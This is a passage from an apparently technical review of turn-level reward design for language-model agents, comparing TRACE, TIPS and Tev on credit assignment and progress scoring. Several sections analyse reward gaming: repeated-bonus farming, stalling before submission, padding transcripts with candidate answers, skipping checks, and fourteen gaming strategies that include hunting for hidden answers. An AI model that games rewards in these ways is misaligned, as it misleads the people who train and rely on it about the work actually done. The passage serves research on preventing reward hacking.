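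Halving the gap earns a credit of log 2, or about 0.69, whether the gap was large or small. The credits add up to log(d₀/d_T), where d₀ is the initial gap and d_T is the final gap, so intermediate turns that leave the gap unchanged can't raise the total.

However, a search may only bring up a link, and the answer becomes predictable when the agent opens the page a turn later. Tao and colleagues therefore look three turns ahead with a discount of 0.8:

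c_k = (δ_k + 0.8δ_{k+1} + 0.64δ_{k+2}) / 2.44

The last two tool calls have fewer turns ahead of them, so their sums have fewer terms and a smaller divisor. The last three also get an extra share of the final outcome. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that these credits no longer cancel exactly. In a run with many turns, a gain in the first turn counts for a total of 0.41 across all the credits, a gain in the middle for 1, and a gain in the last tool call for 1.71.

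Even exact cancellation would not preserve the best policy, because each turn's tokens receive only the advantage from the final outcome plus 0.2 times their own c_k. They don't receive later turns' credits, so those credits can't cancel an early gain. This trains the policy at each turn to make the answer more predictable within about three turns, like the short-horizon learners in the section on discounting. But TRACE can reward a good search in a run that fails, which TIPS can't.

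A run ends when the agent answers, uses up its tool calls or reaches a length limit. A run that ends without an answer gets no correctness reward but keeps its turn credits. If all eight attempts at a question get the same outcome reward, the outcome advantage is zero and only the turn credits provide a signal.

Tao and colleagues compared TRACE with GRPO trained on final outcomes alone, using the same data and tools. TRACE raised the average score over four search benchmarks from 29.5 to 34.0 for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 32.5 to 38.1 for a 30-billion-parameter model. Each figure comes from a single training run. On the one benchmark that used a fixed set of documents, the smaller model scored 30.0 with GRPO and 35.6 with TRACE's three-turn window, but only 28.9 with the longest window tested. Tao and colleagues suggest that a long window credits turns for later progress that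 they contributed little to.

### Tev: checkable states of a workspace

The first two methods need a short answer to predict. In *TEV*, Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026) reward progress on tasks that end in a set of files, such as rebuilding a damaged sales database. Their programs generate a complete and correct world, such as a company's customers and transactions, write it out as files, and then damage the files in known ways. Because the programs keep the original world, they can grade every intermediate state of the repair. Hu and colleagues built 1,170 such tasks, with a median of six stages each.

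A task has a list of checkable results v, with weights w_v that add up to 1. The progress score of a workspace s is

Φ(s) = Σ_v w_v · m_v(s)

where m_v is the lowest score among result v and everything it depends on. A correct summary table built on a wrong list of transactions therefore earns nothing. The reward for a turn is 0.25 times the change in Φ, with γ = 1. Since Φ starts at zero, the total for a run is

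R = (1 if the agent submits work that passes, otherwise 0) + 0.25 · Φ(final workspace)

The intermediate terms cancel, but Hu and colleagues deliberately keep the final one, so this is not policy-invariant shaping. They keep it because outcome-only training often provides no learning signal. If a model passes a task 5% of the time, a group of eight attempts contains no success 66% of the time, and GRPO then gives every attempt an advantage of zero. Setting the final potential to zero would again give all those failures the same total reward. In a test on 24 groups of eight attempts at a database task, all 192 attempts failed, but the progress scores differed within every group.

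An agent that reaches its limit of 64 tool calls or 65,536 tokens without submitting receives a reward of 0.25Φ. Finished work earns 1.25 if the agent submits it and 0.25 if it never does. Incomplete work receives the same reward whether the agent submits it or runs out of budget.

The price of keeping the final term is that a less successful policy can score higher. Suppose policy A passes half the time and achieves nothing when it fails, while policy B passes 45% of the time and gets 90% of the way when it fails. Their expected rewards are

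A: 0.50 × 1.25 = 0.625

B: 0.45 × 1.25 + 0.55 × 0.25 × 0.9 ≈ 0.686

Training would favour B, but Hu and colleagues prove that such a reversal can happen only if the pass rates differ by less than 20 percentage points. Any run that passes still earns more than any run that fails.

The direct comparison with outcome-only training used a 9-billion-parameter model and 18 test tasks, with five attempts at each. Training on final outcomes alone gave an average graded score of 0.25, no better than before training, while progress rewards gave 0.29. The number of tasks solved at least once rose from one to two (6% to 11%). Progress rewards also took about half as much computation per training step, 9.0 GPU-hours instead of 16.7, because training discards groups in which every attempt earns the same reward. A 27-billion-parameter model went from three solved tasks to five, but that comparison is with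 the untrained model.

### Tev's guards against gaming

Hu and colleagues admit a task only if it passes several automatic checks. Fourteen gaming strategies must score exactly zero on both the progress score and the final test. These strategies include leaving the output empty, copying the input, writing correctly formatted files with no real content, and looking for the hidden answers. Each part of the reward must fall when a program damages the result that part is meant to measure. The progress score must stay between 0 and 1 for partly correct work, rise to 1 over the course of a known solution, and fall when the agent destroys finished work. The reference solutions, the progress scorer and the final test share no code, so a bug in one doesn't automatically carry over to the others. None of the grading code is in the agent's workspace.

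These checks are much stricter than looking at the average score, and they cover the kind of fault that ruined many of the robotic progress scores. But a fixed list of fourteen strategies can't rule out strategies that aren't on it. The probes also start from the untouched workspace, so they are less informative about an agent that does half the work honestly and then games the rest.

### Bonuses that an agent can collect again

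Designers often give a fixed bonus for each useful-looking event, which is simpler than a progress score. Suppose a coding agent has 60 turns and earns 1 point for an accepted patch and 0.1 for each passing test run. The agent first gets the tests to pass at turn 20.

| Behaviour | Bonus every time | Bonus once | Change in a score for passing tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Submit at turn 21 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
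| Rerun the tests every turn, submit at turn 60 | 5.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Rerun the tests until time runs out | 4.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

With the repeated bonus, an agent that never submits earns almost four times as much reward as one that finishes promptly. An agent can also earn more by splitting up its work. If it runs the tests after each of ten small edits instead of after one large edit, and they pass each time, it earns ten bonuses for the same patch. Under the other two rules, neither strategy earns extra reward.

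*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports this failure in training, though in a small grid world and with an agent that was not a language model. A language model wrote rewards for an agent that had to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. One of these rewards gave 0.02 points for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and reached the goal only about 5% of the time. With the paper's discount factor of 0.99, endless steps forward are worth up to 2 points, which could outweigh the reward for finishing.

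Wang and colleagues call this "reward flooding". The other common failure in their audit was a reward based on a misreading of the environment, such as confusing the numbers that stand for actions. More rarely, a bonus was too small to have any effect. They also note that repeated bonuses can favour longer episodes or a delayed ending, and that even a one-time bonus can change which behaviour is best. In the coding example, suppose a method that always collects the 0.1 bonus leads to an accepted patch 85% of the time, and a method that never collects it succeeds 90% of the time. Their expected total rewards are 0.95 and 0.90, so the method that succeeds less often has the higher expected reward.

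One remedy for a flawed reward written by a language model is to train the agent briefly, look for warning signs and ask the model to rewrite the reward. One warning sign is an average reward above 0.5 with a success rate below 20%. On the key-and-door task, success rose from 58.3% with the first version of the reward to 97.6% after rewriting. That gain overstates the value of the warnings, because the rewriting prompts also contained general advice that the first prompt lacked. When both prompts had the same advice, none of the six differences across three models and two tasks was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The warning for high reward with low success also gave false alarms. In a small test on another task, success rose from 71% to 100% when that warning was removed.

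The evidence is less direct for language-model agents. Xie and colleagues compared TIPS with a fixed bonus of 0.1 for every tool call that ran without an error. One version added 0.15 whenever an accepted answer appeared in the results. An agent could collect both bonuses after every search. Even the better version for each model size lowered accuracy when added to PPO, from 37.3% to 29.5% for the larger model and from 30.2% to 28.2% for the smaller one. The version that rewarded answers in the results often made the larger model's training collapse. These results fit the problem of repeated bonuses, but the experiments don't show agents repeating searches to collect the bonuses.

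Xie and colleagues tried rewarding only new highs in the teacher's score, so that the agent couldn't earn credit for the same progress twice. This gave 35.2% accuracy, below plain PPO, compared with 40.9% when every change in the score, up or down, counted toward the reward. They suggest that the drops carry useful information about turns that misled the agent.

### Answer-like text and late checks

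TRACE credits a turn when the answer becomes predictable, which can be before the agent has good reason to believe it. In one of Tao and colleagues' examples, the question was which of two airlines had won an employer award. The first search brought up the right airline's careers page and earned 6.39. A later search of the page for the year of the award earned 0.10. (The examples seem to use a smaller offset than the 0.1 used in training, so only the relative sizes matter.)

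This correctly credits an agent for finding the answer, as Tao and colleagues say, but it also creates an incentive to fill the transcript with likely answers. An agent that doesn't know the answer could list twenty candidate companies in a search query, which the reference model also reads. This is an inference from the formula, and Tao and colleagues don't report agents doing it. Under TIPS, listing candidates would not raise the total, because the final zero cancels the gain. Tev's score depends only on the files, so mentioning an answer doesn't raise it.

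A late check can earn nothing if it only confirms what the agent has already found. In another example, an agent had to name the venue of a boxing match. Its three tool calls earned 0.88, 5.86 and 0.00, and its final answer earned 0.00. The second call opened a match report that named the venue, and the third only confirmed it. A check can also earn a negative reward if the agent misinterprets the result. One agent already had enough evidence for the right answer when it searched a page for a surname. It found no match and wrongly concluded that nobody had that name, and the turn earned −4.05.

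So once the answer is nearly certain, another check can gain almost nothing and can lose several points. Because the window is shorter at the end, a discovery also gets more credit when fewer checks follow it. A discovery worth 6 gets the full 6 if it comes in the last tool call, 3.3 if one confirming check follows, and 2.5 if two or more follow. The agent is therefore likely to answer as soon as it finds something plausible.

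There are two reasons to expect less damage than this suggests. First, a check that exposes a false lead makes the correct answer more predictable, so it receives credit, and only checks that confirm a lead receive none. Second, the advantage from the final outcome still favours checks that prevent mistakes. Again, it is only an inference that agents learn to skip checks. Tao and colleagues observed that runs grew longer sooner under TRACE than under GRPO, so any pull towards early answers was not strong enough to shorten the runs at that stage.

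Software work makes the problem harder because a useful check may lead to a repair many turns later. TRACE's window would miss a repair five turns after the check. Tev passes all later progress back to earlier turns without discounting, so the check gets credit for the repair however late it comes. But Tev also gives no credit for work outside its list of checkable results, so if the list omits documentation or security, the progress score gives the agent no reason to spend turns on them.

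Late turns can also get too little credit because of what they are compared with. Suppose an agent raises Φ to 0.8 by turn 10 and to 0.9 at turn 30. The progress reward still to come is 0.225 at the first turn and only 0.025 at turn 30. If training compares every turn with one average for all turns, turn 30 falls below that average even though it made progress. Hu and colleagues therefore compare each turn with the same turn number in other attempts. With a single average for all turns, their small model solved one of the 18 tasks instead of two, a difference too small to show that comparing by turn number works better.

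### Unfinished work

Hu and colleagues also tested a version that rewarded the level of Φ after every turn instead of the change in Φ. Runs became longer, and more of them used up their whole context before the agent submitted anything. This is the clearest observation here of a language-model agent leaving work unfinished under a turn-level reward. It resembles the robots that wait at 90% progress, but the cause is less certain because this version also used γ = 0, so a turn earned nothing for helping the agent to submit later. Either change could have weakened the incentive to finish.

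Tev's normal reward adds a full point for submitting finished work, so holding it back is a mistake, but there is no penalty for delay. An agent that doubts its work will pass loses no reward by continuing to work until just before the limit, provided it still submits in time. In one group of eight attempts by the trained model, five ran out of context, and another produced a complete database but never submitted it. These results don't show that the reward caused the delay, because the untrained model ran out of context in 52% of its attempts across the dataset.

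TRACE may have a similar weakness on very hard questions. When every attempt fails, an agent that keeps finding relevant pages gets more reward than one that gives up and guesses, even if it never answers. This extra reward is useful while the agent is learning to search. Once it can search well, it has to learn to stop from the outcome reward, which is possible only when some attempts succeed and others fail. Tao and colleagues found that turn credit needs a moderate weight for this reason. In their tests, the score fell from 35.6 to 31.1 when the weight was too high.

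### When the only verdict is a person's opinion

All three methods depend on knowing the right result in advance. TIPS and TRACE need the correct answer, and Tev needs the original, undamaged world. A person who asks for a market analysis has neither, and can only judge the report once it is finished.

One option is to treat an existing good report as the answer and reward turns that make its text more predictable. Tao and colleagues doubt that this works for long or open-ended outputs. An agent writing a different but equally good report would appear to make no progress. They suggest measuring something else, such as whether code runs, or dividing the task into parts that a program can check. This helps with the checkable parts but leaves out much of what the person judges, such as whether the analysis addresses the right question.

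Another option is to have a language model judge each turn. Zhang describes a mixed approach that checks turns automatically where possible and uses a judge for work that no program can verify, such as planning and communication. In some methods the judge is also given information that the agent lacks, such as the complete run or a reference solution. Judges are convenient, but their scores can be poor guides for training. When Xie and colleagues added a judge's scores for each turn to GRPO, accuracy was 28.2%, compared with 28.5% without them, even though the questions had known answers. Like MONA's overseer, a judge that scores turns before the outcome is known has to recognise a good plan in advance.

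A third option is to use RUDDER's method: train a model on past verdicts to predict the person's opinion, then reward each turn by how much it changes the prediction. But an agent that works for hours receives few verdicts, and a model trained on so few examples may learn to predict higher ratings from charts and polish long before it learns to do so from careful checking.

It is also hard to check whether these scores are right. Zhang distinguishes a turn that predicts success from a turn that causes it, and shows that transcripts alone may not be enough to tell them apart. Suppose a website has a hidden fault half the time, the agent reloads the page exactly when the fault is present, and every run succeeds. Reloading may have fixed a fault that would have made the run fail, and would have been harmless on a healthy page. Or the fault may not have mattered, and reloading a healthy page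 would have made the run fail. The transcripts are identical in both cases, but on average reloading helps in the first and hurts in the second.

To find out which of two actions is better at a given turn, a researcher has to restore the environment to its state before that turn, try both actions and compare the results. This takes only computing time if a program judges the results, but a human judge would have to read 600 finished reports to test all 60 turns of a single run, at two actions per turn and five continuations per action.
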